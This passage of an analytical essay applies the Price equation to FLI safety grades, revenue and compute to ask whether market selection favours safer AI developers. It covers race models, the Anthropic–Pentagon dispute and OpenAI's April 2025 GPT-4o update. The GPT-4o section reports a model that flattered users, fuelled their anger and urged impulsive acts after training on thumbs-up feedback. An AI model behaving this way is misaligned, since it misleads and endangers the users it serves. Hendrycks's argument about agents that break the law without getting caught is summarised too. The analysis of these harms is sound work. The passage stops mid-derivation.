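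The simple hypothesis is that safety falls within firms while selection between them favors it. This measure does not show that pattern over this year, since neither company's score fell. The positive between-developer term does not mean that customers were paying for safety, since Anthropic seems to have grown mainly by selling a coding tool to businesses.

### Other measures of size

The two revenue figures are calculated differently, a possibility Fortune (2026) raised in August. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI was an attempt to restate its revenue by Anthropic's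 method, and that the figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method.

That is a ratio of 1.4. Multiplying OpenAI's August figure by 1.4 raises it from $40 billion to $56 billion and lowers Anthropic's final share from 62% to 54%. The ratio for mid-2025 isn't known. The between-developer term is +0.17 if that ratio was also 1.4, and +0.14 if the two methods gave the same result then.

Annualised revenue also depends on a short period of sales. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). When a company can double its revenue in three months, measuring a few weeks earlier or later changes the result.

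Using revenue from completed quarters avoids the extrapolation and fits the grades better, because FLI stopped collecting evidence on 24 June in 2025 and on 3 June in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, puts OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 at about $4.3 billion, an average of about $2.15 billion a quarter. These numbers give a between-developer term of +0.20. OpenAI was growing, so its actual second-quarter revenue was probably above $2.15 billion, which would make the term slightly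 larger.

Measuring the companies' size by computing power changes the result much more. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If we assume that chips grew at the same rates as spending, and project both companies half a year back and half a year forward from December, Anthropic's share of their combined chips rises from 37% to only 44%. The between-developer term drops to +0.04 and the inside term rises to +0.11. The between-developer term stays between +0.03 and +0.04 across the wide ranges around the chip estimates. It is much more sensitive to the growth rates, and would be zero if both companies had grown threefold.

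When developers are weighted by users, OpenAI nearly determines the average. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and OpenAI now serves about a billion people. Without comparable figures for Claude at both dates, we can only bound the two terms. If Anthropic had less than a tenth of the two companies' users at both dates, the between-developer term is between -0.05 and +0.05, and the within-developer term is at least +0.16.

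| Measure of share | Anthropic's share | Between-developer term | Inside term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | 28% to 62% | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Same, OpenAI restated in 2026 only | 28% to 54% | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Same, OpenAI restated at both dates | 22% to 54% | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Second-quarter revenue | 27% to 63% | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Computing power (extrapolated) | 37% to 44% | +0.04 | +0.11 |
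| Users (bound) | under 10% at both dates | −0.05 to +0.05 | +0.16 to +0.18 |

The inside term is a weighted average of the two changes in score. Both scores rose, so the term must be positive in every row, between +0.02 and +0.18. But which term is larger depends on the choice of measure.

The shift in revenue may also have stopped. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion earlier that month, so Anthropic had 61.8% of the two companies' combined revenue, almost the same as in August. A between-developer term calculated from August onward would so far be about zero.

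### Starting from December

FLI published another edition halfway through the year, the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). These are the scores of every graded company in the three editions:

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
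| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in July 2025) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slipped on safety since December. You and Bye put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, or 30%. From then to July 2026, the between-developer term is 0.319 × 0.36, or +0.115, and the within-developer term is −0.018. The within-developer term has therefore changed sign, and the result now has the form the hypothesis predicts, with a loss within the firms and a larger gain between them.

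I would not lean on it, one might say, and the arithmetic of the grades explains why.

The fall is tiny. One letter step usually changes a grade by 0.3. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, a company's overall score would drop by 0.007 if one reviewer graded it one step lower in one domain. Four such decisions would produce OpenAI's fall of 0.03, and one or two would produce Anthropic's fall of 0.01. The published letters make the change look bigger because OpenAI's score crossed the boundary at 2.3, which moved it from C+ to C.

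The December edition also changes how the full year's total divides between the two terms. From July to December 2025, the between-developer term is +0.012 and the inside term is +0.156. Adding the two half-years gives +0.13 between developers and +0.14 inside them, while the single calculation for the whole year gave +0.18 and +0.08. The total is the same, but the inside term is now slightly larger.

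This happens because the one-year version uses weights from the wrong dates. OpenAI's score rose in the autumn of 2025, when it still had about 70% of the revenue, but the one-year version weights that rise by OpenAI's final share, 38%. Most of the shift in revenue came in 2026, when the gap between the scores was 0.36, but the one-year version multiplies the whole shift by the July 2025 gap of 0.54. Shorter periods follow events more closely, but each one has more grading noise.

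### Changes in the indicators and the reviewers

An inside term of +0.08 could come from a change in the index rather than in the companies. One check is to run the partition separately for each of FLI's six domains, because only three of them kept the same indicators throughout. The grades below run from July 2025 to July 2026, and shares are based on annualised revenue.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Between-developer term | Inside term |
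|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Same | C+ to C+ | C to C+ | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Safety frameworks | Same | C to B− | C to C+ | 0 | +0.55 |
| Existential safety | Same | D to D+ | F to D+ | +0.34 | +0.68 |
| Current harms | Changed | B− to B− | B to C | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| Governance | Changed | A− to B | C− to C | +0.68 | −0.32 |
| Information sharing | Changed | A− to B+ | B to B− | +0.24 | −0.36 |

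The six rows average +0.21 and +0.05, close to the +0.18 and +0.08 from the overall scores. They don't match exactly because FLI publishes domain scores only as rounded letter grades.

The inside term is positive in all three domains with stable indicators and negative in all three where FLI changed the indicators, so new indicators probably don't explain the overall rise and may have hidden part of it. But in governance and information sharing, the inside term is negative and the between-developer term is positive, which is the pattern missing from the overall score.

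Anthropic's lower governance grade may be due to a change in the index itself. After July 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved its indicator on lobbying from governance to information sharing, and Anthropic's governance grade fell from A− to B− in the next edition, before recovering to B. A change in the index is a less likely explanation for the fall in information sharing grades. That domain grew from six indicators to ten in December, but in that edition Anthropic still received an A− and OpenAI a B. Both grades fell only afterwards, while the ten indicators stayed the same.

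A domain grade can also miss a change that many people would consider important. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the same edition criticised the company and three rivals for weakening their commitments to pause development.

From December to July, FLI added indicators only to the current harms domain. Both companies' grades clearly improved in that domain. The only other domain where both improved was existential safety, and the improvement there was small. Without current harms, the inside term since December is about −0.09 instead of −0.02, so the recent decline looks larger in the domains where FLI added no indicators.

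The change in reviewers is a bigger problem, because only four of the seven who graded in July 2026 had also graded in July 2025. If the new panel graded every developer 0.08 higher than the old panel would have, that would account for the entire within-developer term for the year, though the between-developer term would still be +0.18.

The other companies' grades give a rough idea of how much the panel's standards may have changed. Seven developers have grades from both July editions, and their median change is +0.18. If more lenient grading explains all of that, Anthropic actually declined by 0.16, OpenAI did not change, and the inside term is −0.10. The median change since December is −0.09. If stricter grading explains all of that, the inside term for those months rises from −0.02 to +0.07. Both corrections reverse the sign of the inside term. They are probably too strong, because companies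 copy one another's practices and can improve or decline together, but nobody outside FLI can separate these shared changes from changes in grading.

DeepSeek's scores rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, which is a reason to take the problem seriously. The company could have transformed its safety practices and then abandoned them that quickly, but a change in how reviewers judged it seems more likely.

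The problem is larger if the calculation starts from the first edition, from December 2024. According to the United Nations University, that edition gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. Annualised revenue at the start of 2025 was about $1 billion for Anthropic and $5 billion for OpenAI. From then to July 2025 the inside term is about +0.76, nine times the figure for the following year. FLI revised its indicators in between, which presumably explains a good part of that jump.

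### The other graded developers

Google DeepMind and Meta are too large to ignore, but their AI revenue is very hard to isolate. Epoch AI once tried to estimate Google DeepMind's from web visits and app use, because the revenue Google DeepMind reports consists of payments from other parts of Google. The estimate allowed for revenue per user to be up to five times higher or lower, which makes it too uncertain to use for calculating market share.

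Estimates of computing power cover five graded companies at the same date. Holding their shares fixed at the December 2025 estimates sets the between-developer term to zero, so the calculation covers only the inside term. The shares are 28% for OpenAI, 26% for Google DeepMind, 19% for Anthropic, 16% for Meta and 10% for xAI. With these weights, the inside term is +0.10 from July 2025 and −0.045 from December, the same signs as for the two companies alone. The second figure is negative only because xAI's score fell by 0.52, and without xAI it is +0.01.

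For Chinese developers there is one useful revenue figure. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, which would make them 9% of the combined group. FLI doesn't grade all six. Suppose, though, that as a block they started with a score of 0.50, roughly the average of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek in July 2025. Their share at that time is unknown, and it matters a lot:

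- If it was 20%, the between-developer term is +0.36, because low-scoring firms lost ground.
- If it was 5%, the term is +0.10.
- If it was close to zero, the term is about +0.01.

Measured by revenue and under these assumptions, adding the Chinese firms could put the term almost anywhere from zero to twice the original result, but could not make it negative.

If developers were weighted by use instead of revenue, the between-developer term could turn negative. Several of these firms release their models' weights, and people who run those models on their own machines pay the developer nothing. Suppose the block supplied 5% of all use in mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic divided the rest in proportion to their revenue. If the block's share then rose above 14%, its growth would outweigh the shift from OpenAI to Anthropic. No public dataset can show whether that happened.

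### Entrants and leavers

Mistral, a French developer, got its first FLI grade in July 2026. It has no starting score, so neither the covariance nor the inside term can include it. The solution is to run the partition on the developers present at both dates, rescale their shares to add up to one, and then add separate terms for arrivals and departures.

Let e be the entrant's share at the end and z_e its score, and let C′ be the continuing developers' average at the end. The full average at the end is (1 − e)C′ + e·z_e, which is the same as C′ + e(z_e − C′). A developer that leaves, with starting share x and score z_x, changes the starting average in the same way, with C as the continuing developers' average at the start. Subtracting one from the other gives

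Δz̄ = between-developer term + inside term + e(z_e − C′) − x(z_x − C)

The average score falls when a developer that scores below the continuing developers' average enters the market, and rises when such a developer leaves. If a developer with 5% of the market and a score of 0.5 closed down while the others averaged 2.25, the average would rise by about 0.09 even though no developer had become safer. That increase is larger than the whole inside term for Anthropic and OpenAI.

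Mistral scored 0.33. An estimate by You and Bye puts every dedicated developer other than the two leaders below $1 billion a year, so Mistral's share was at most 1/106, or 0.9%. At its largest, Mistral's entry term is 0.0094 × (0.33 − 2.52), or −0.02, which is small but as large as the inside term since December.

It would also be misleading to report it as a change in the industry. Mistral was selling models well before FLI graded it, with annualised revenue of around $40 million in November 2024. Alibaba Cloud, which FLI added in December 2025, was also already in the market. The entry term should be kept for companies that are new to the market. An analyst can leave the others out until they have two grades, or assume an earlier grade and say so.

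### What stays hidden inside the inside term

These company-level scores don't show how much of the inside term is selection and how much is revision, though for some indicators the split is easy in principle. Every variant within a company shares the same whistleblowing policy and corporate structure, so any change in these is revision.

Indicators based on tests of models are different because a developer's grade would fall in the same way whether users had moved to a model with weaker safeguards or the company had altered a model they were already using. OpenAI's grade for current harms, for example, fell from B to C− between July and December 2025 and then recovered to C. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes much of the general drop in current-harms grades to incidents involving ChatGPT.

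This also limits how much the positive result for the year counts against the hypothesis. OpenAI's gain of 0.18 could be the sum of a selection term of −0.10 and a revision term of +0.28, if users moved away from its more carefully tested products while management tightened the rules for all of them. It could equally be a revision term of +0.18 with no selection.

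## What makes safer developers grow or shrink

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, revenue moved toward Anthropic, the developer with the higher safety grade. To judge whether safety caused any of that movement, we need to know how a safety record can affect growth.

### Six routes from safety to growth

The covariance has a convenient property here. If an analyst can divide each developer's growth factor into parts with different causes, so that W = 1 + g₁ + g₂ + …, then

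Cov(W, Z) = Cov(g₁, Z) + Cov(g₂, Z) + …

and each cause contributes its own piece of the between-developer term. One piece covers causes unrelated to safety, such as a better coding tool. It can be large if the developers with good tools happen to have good safety grades too. The other pieces come from these routes:

| Route | Likely sign | Data that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' trust | Positive if the practice protects the customer; unclear if it protects other people | Reasons customers give for choosing or leaving a supplier |
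| Recruitment | Positive | Job offers accepted and declined; staff moves between developers |
| Investors | Either | Cost of raising money, for developers with similar revenue and growth |
| Government contracts and orders | Positive if officials require safeguards; negative if they reject them | Contracts won and lost, with the terms in dispute |
| Liability | Positive if harm leads to large payments | Judgments, settlements and insurance premiums, relative to revenue |
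| Time and computing power | Negative | Days from the end of training to release; share of chips used for safety work |

Safety tests delay sales and use chips that could otherwise serve customers. But being careful should also help a developer grow, if it attracts researchers who worry about AI and its models improve as a result. Hiring may take years to affect sales, while a delayed release affects them at once. A calculation over one year will therefore tend to include the sales lost to safety testing and leave out some of the benefits.

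Investors have reasons both for and against backing safer developers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. Valuations don't settle whether investors favour safer developers. According to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, a 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, while OpenAI put its own value at $852 billion in March. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) gives annualised revenue in early April as over $30 billion for Anthropic and $24 to $25 billion for OpenAI. On these figures, investors valued OpenAI at about 35 times its revenue and Anthropic at no more than 32 times, so the safer company received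 no premium. But Anthropic counts more of its partners' sales as revenue, and restating OpenAI's revenue the same way could lower OpenAI's multiple to about 25.

### The argument that careless developers win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that less careful developers will outcompete more careful ones. Natural selection requires variation, some continuity between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks says AI systems meet all three conditions, and cites the Price equation to support the claim that continuity requires only similarity, not copying.

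The argument for a negative sign is that less constrained AI agents have more ways to make money. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, and also some profitable things that agent can't. Companies that use the less constrained agent will tend to do better, and their rivals will have to follow or lose ground. Hendrycks accepts that developers have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them.

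The supporting evidence is historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable, but even their makers don't fully understand them. This is good evidence that the field gave up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about the between-developer term, because average transparency also falls when existing companies switch to deep learning, which belongs to the inside term. Hendrycks himself expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger designs.

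The options argument also leaves out what buyers want. A company might not want an agent that breaks the law whenever it can get away with it, since such an agent could also cheat the company.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a model in which the sign can be worked out. Two developers race to build a transformative AI system, which takes T steps of safe work. A safe developer pays a cost c at each step. An unsafe one avoids this cost and works s times as fast, so it finishes in T/s steps. The faster developer earns b at each step and a much larger prize, B, at the end, and developers who tie split the rewards. An unsafe developer has a disaster with probability p_r, in which case it loses everything it has earned.

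In the paper's short race, T is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. The prize is worth 100 per step, so b and c hardly matter. Leaving them out, as Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, partly do in a later version of the model, gives these average winnings per step when p_r is 0.6:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
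| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers split a prize worth 100 per step, so each earns 50. An unsafe developer reaches the prize in two-thirds of the time, which raises its value to 150 per step. But it keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so the average is 60. Two unsafe developers split that 60 and earn 30 each. A developer earns more by being unsafe whether its rival is safe or unsafe, yet both earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

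Two thresholds follow. Both developers being safe beats both being unsafe when 1/2 > s(1 − p_r)/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Developers in the model copy whoever earns more. Safe development spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires 1/2 > 3s(1 − p_r)/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe development spreads although all the developers would be better off if they were safe. Above 0.78, the danger is high enough to make developers careful without regulation. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better in the model even for the group, but the main version counts only the developers' own winnings.

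The result can reverse in a long race. If T is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the 4 a developer can earn at each step matters much more. Safe developers then do better unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of getting caught are low. The paper even finds conditions in which developers are too cautious for their own collective good.

In the model, "spread" means copying, so it belongs to the inside term. Only the winnings can affect the between-developer term, and only if developers turn them into market share. Those winnings depend heavily on the assumption that a safe developer gets none of the prize when its unsafe rival has a disaster. If the safe developer could instead finish the race and collect the prize, then at a risk of 0.6 it would average 60 per step, exactly as much as its unsafe rival.

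The prize also goes entirely to whoever finishes first, however small the lead. A developer that gained only 5% in speed by skipping safety work would win every race against a safe rival unless it had a disaster, and the dilemma zone would run from 0.05 to 0.68. The market since 2025 looks more like the long race than the short one. Developers have earned tens of billions of dollars along the way, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting well behind. A decisive prize could still lie ahead, though. Nobody has published an estimate of s for real developers, which would require records of how much earlier each model could have come out with less safety work.

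The higher-graded developer's revenue grew faster over the year, which so far goes against both the simple form of Hendrycks's prediction and the short race. But the figures cover only two companies, and Hendrycks was mainly concerned with future agents that work with much less human oversight.

### What business customers bought

The positive case rests mostly on data from businesses. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, tracks the share of its customers that pay each AI supplier. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Ramp's index covers more than 50,000 American businesses. The figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* for October, *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) for December and January, *What drives AI adoption?* for February and March, and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* for April.

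| | Pay for Anthropic | Pay for OpenAI | OpenAI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 21.5 |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | 20.1 |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16.4 |
| February 2026 | – | – | about 11 |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | −2.1 |

Payment records show what businesses chose, but not why. The available evidence mostly points to coding. Martin Cid Magazine attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses and developers using its programming tools, because its models are good at writing and reviewing code. OpenAI's response suggests the same. Latin Post reports that Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that Anthropic's gains with businesses should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI needed to "nail productivity" for business customers. Simo had good reason to identify the real cause,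 and her proposed remedy was a more useful product.

Safety could still have helped. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from a firm that sells market analysis, lists reliability and security among the things now under scrutiny in the business AI market. A company that lets an AI agent edit its software wants one that doesn't delete files or invent results. Some of the work that makes a coding tool dependable may also improve a developer's safety grade. If so, an analyst who removed all growth in coding from the comparison would also remove part of the effect of safety.

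This argument covers practices that protect the buyer, but it doesn't extend easily to those that protect strangers, such as refusing to help design a weapon, because the buyer gets little in return. To estimate how much coding ability buyers would give up for each kind of safety, researchers could show purchasing managers many pairs of imaginary suppliers that differ in price, coding ability, reliability and policy on dangerous uses, and ask which they would pick.

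### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic visibly suffered for the kind of policy that protects strangers. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

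Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, from the court's opinion, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the broader terms on 24 February and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then taken over the work in a deal worth up to $200 million.

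The contract was small beside Anthropic's other business, but the company feared much larger losses. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the claims in its court filings:

- Anthropic expected to lose over $150 million a year in revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts.
- It had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, which could shrink or disappear if defense contractors cut ties.
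- A partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending an expected $100 million in sales.
- One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, citing the dispute.
- In total, the government's actions could reduce revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, so it had an incentive to make the harm look large. The lost sales to named types of customer are more convincing than the total, and they show that a government order can affect customers who have no military business.

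Consumers, by contrast, moved towards Claude. It ranked around 42nd among free iPhone apps in early February, according to KQ2. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude was first in American app downloads on 28 February, the day after Anthropic lost the contract. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% the same day (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By Anthropic's count, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the following week (Fortune, 2026).

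Given the timing, the dispute very likely caused much of this surge. But Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl a few weeks earlier, and updates to Claude were already in the news for their effect on software companies' share prices. A download ranking also reflects new downloads, not how many people use an app or keep using it. KQ2 noted that Claude was still far less popular than ChatGPT.

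Ramp observed that business adoption of Anthropic accelerated after the designation and concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". The table above is more consistent with that conclusion than with Anthropic benefiting from the dispute. OpenAI's lead shrank by 3.7 points in January, about 5.4 in February, about 6.4 in March and 6.7 in April. The pace was already increasing before the refusal, and it increased at least as much from January to February as in either of the next two months. There is no apparent break in the trend in either direction. However, losses among defense contractors and gains among sympathetic businesses could have cancelled out, and a judge had temporarily blocked the designation by the time Ramp wrote about March.

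The dispute changed several things at once, so it doesn't work as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes one thing for some companies and leaves others alone. Anthropic kept an existing safeguard, the government punished the company, and the publicity made it famous. OpenAI can't serve as an unaffected comparison, because it gained the contract and faced a boycott in the same week. Anthropic's coding products were also growing quickly throughout, for reasons that had begun months earlier. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, and no published figure separates the growth due to coding from the growth due to sympathy or other causes.

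We can put a rough limit on the dispute's effect. Suppose it cost Anthropic $5 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2026. If none of that went to OpenAI, Anthropic would have had 63.6% of the two companies' revenue without the dispute, instead of 61.9%, and the between-developer term would have been about 0.01 higher. If OpenAI got all of it, the term would have been about 0.03 higher without the dispute. Both differences are small compared with the +0.18 for the year.

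A better test would compare Anthropic's customers with one another. Defense contractors and other businesses bought the same coding tools but had different exposure to the Pentagon's order, so a difference in their spending after March would measure what the order cost Anthropic. A test of consumer trust would count how many of the people who joined in the first week of March were still paying six months later.

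The courts have so far split on the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a California judge called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*), so some of the cost may still be to come.

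### Liability and the price of accidents

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, through court judgments, settlements and insurance. It helps careful developers grow if they cause less harm than others and the payments are big enough to affect growth. Payments leave a developer less money for chips, staff and lower prices, so their effect on revenue share would be indirect and come later. A judgment of $1 billion would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026, which a company growing as fast as Anthropic could absorb.

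Modest penalties may do little in the race model. Han and colleagues include a chance that an unsafe developer is caught at any step and loses that step's earnings. In the short race, this chance doesn't appear in either threshold, because one step's earnings are trivial next to the prize. Bova and colleagues consider a stronger penalty, in which a regulator forces an unsafe company to slow down. This can give safe developers the advantage where a fine would not. Suppose the regulator stops offenders completely, with the earlier risk of 0.6 and speed advantage of 1.5. The safe developer then earns more on average than its unsafe rival if the regulator catches offenders more than 37.5% of the time.

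Workplace injuries offer a large test of whether existing penalties make safety profitable. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive. They counted an organisation as unsafe if its workers made disabling claims, which were for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or seemed likely to be permanent. Organisations with such claims survived up to 56% longer (Fisher College of Business, *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*). Most of the team had expected safe organisations to survive longer, on the theory that they attract and keep better staff.

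The advantage was largest among bigger, older organisations. For those with more than 100 employees, it lasted until claims totalled just over $9 million in a quarter, which few would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to harm companies that were young, small or growing fast. AI developers are both large and growing fast, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them.

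The team controlled for industry, growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but had no direct evidence of why unsafe organisations lasted longer. An organisation that stays open longer has more time to record an injury, so the result depends on how well the statistical model compares organisations of the same age. Survival is also different from growth, and closures count in the partition's term for departures, not its between-developer term.

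With those reservations, this is the strongest evidence here for a negative sign, and it comes from a state whose safety rules meet or exceed the national standard. Because customers rarely know how many people a supplier has injured, the study is a better guide to AI safeguards that protect outsiders than to reliability, which customers can see.

### Competition between firms and trust within them

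In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele present evidence that looks more hopeful. They tested whether competition between firms makes the people in them more cooperative, using answers to a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

Among 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. In industries where firms outside the 50 largest had a share of sales ten percentage points higher, the share of trusting workers was about two points higher. This correlation could have many causes, but there is also evidence from American states that opened their banking markets to competitors from other states, which made credit easier to get and led to more new firms. Trust began to rise in about the fourth year after the change, with an estimated effect of 1.6 percentage points a year. In Germany, workers who moved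 to more competitive industries became more trusting than those who moved to less competitive ones.

The team then ran an experiment in Paris. Each participant received €10 a round and chose how much to put into a pot shared with one partner. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so participants got back only 75 cents of each euro they contributed. Typical contributions started near €2 and fell below €1. In a competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair, and typical contributions stayed above €6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67% of participants in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the first version.

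Francois and colleagues interpret all this as support for cultural group selection, the theory that cooperative habits spread because groups that have them outcompete groups that don't. According to Darwinian Business (2018), the psychologist Oliver Scott Curry objected that almost any theory of cooperation predicts more of it when cooperating brings greater benefits. The Price equation supports his objection. The researchers shuffled the pairs after every round, so no pair could grow or shrink and the between-group term was zero. The German workers likewise changed their own answers after changing jobs. Both are changes within individuals, though competition between groups may have encouraged them.

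The results suggest that competition between AI developers could improve behaviour inside them without safer developers gaining any share. But in the experiment, a generous pair was more likely to win. Competition between developers would likewise favour safety only where being careful helps a developer beat its rivals.

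## What raises or lowers safety inside a developer

The inside term for Anthropic and OpenAI came to about +0.08 for the year to mid-2026, but company-level grades don't show how much of it came from selecting among a developer's own variants and how much from revising them. Evidence on selection is scarce because developers seldom describe the versions they choose not to release. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an exception. It went badly enough that the company published an account of it, and current and former employees later talked to reporters.

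### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had already updated the model's personality and helpfulness several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one updated model.

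The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The updated model's sycophancy included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

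*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Four employees said that users preferred answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

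OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI had no such test for launches, so the team had only its impressions to set against good test results, and OpenAI released HH.

The rollout of HH began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that the model called them geniuses and praised bad ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that HH was a mistake, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

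That version, GG, was from late March and was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Some flattery therefore survived because it came in the same model as skills the company wanted to keep, a process biologists call indirect selection.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its launch.

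### The launch as a covariance

Let z be a candidate's score on a test of sycophancy, with a high score for a model that rarely flatters, and let p be the candidate's chance of deployment. If there are n candidates, each starts with a weight of 1/n, so its growth factor is p divided by 1/n, or np. The chances add up to one, so the average growth factor is 1, and

Cov(w, z) = Σpz − z̄

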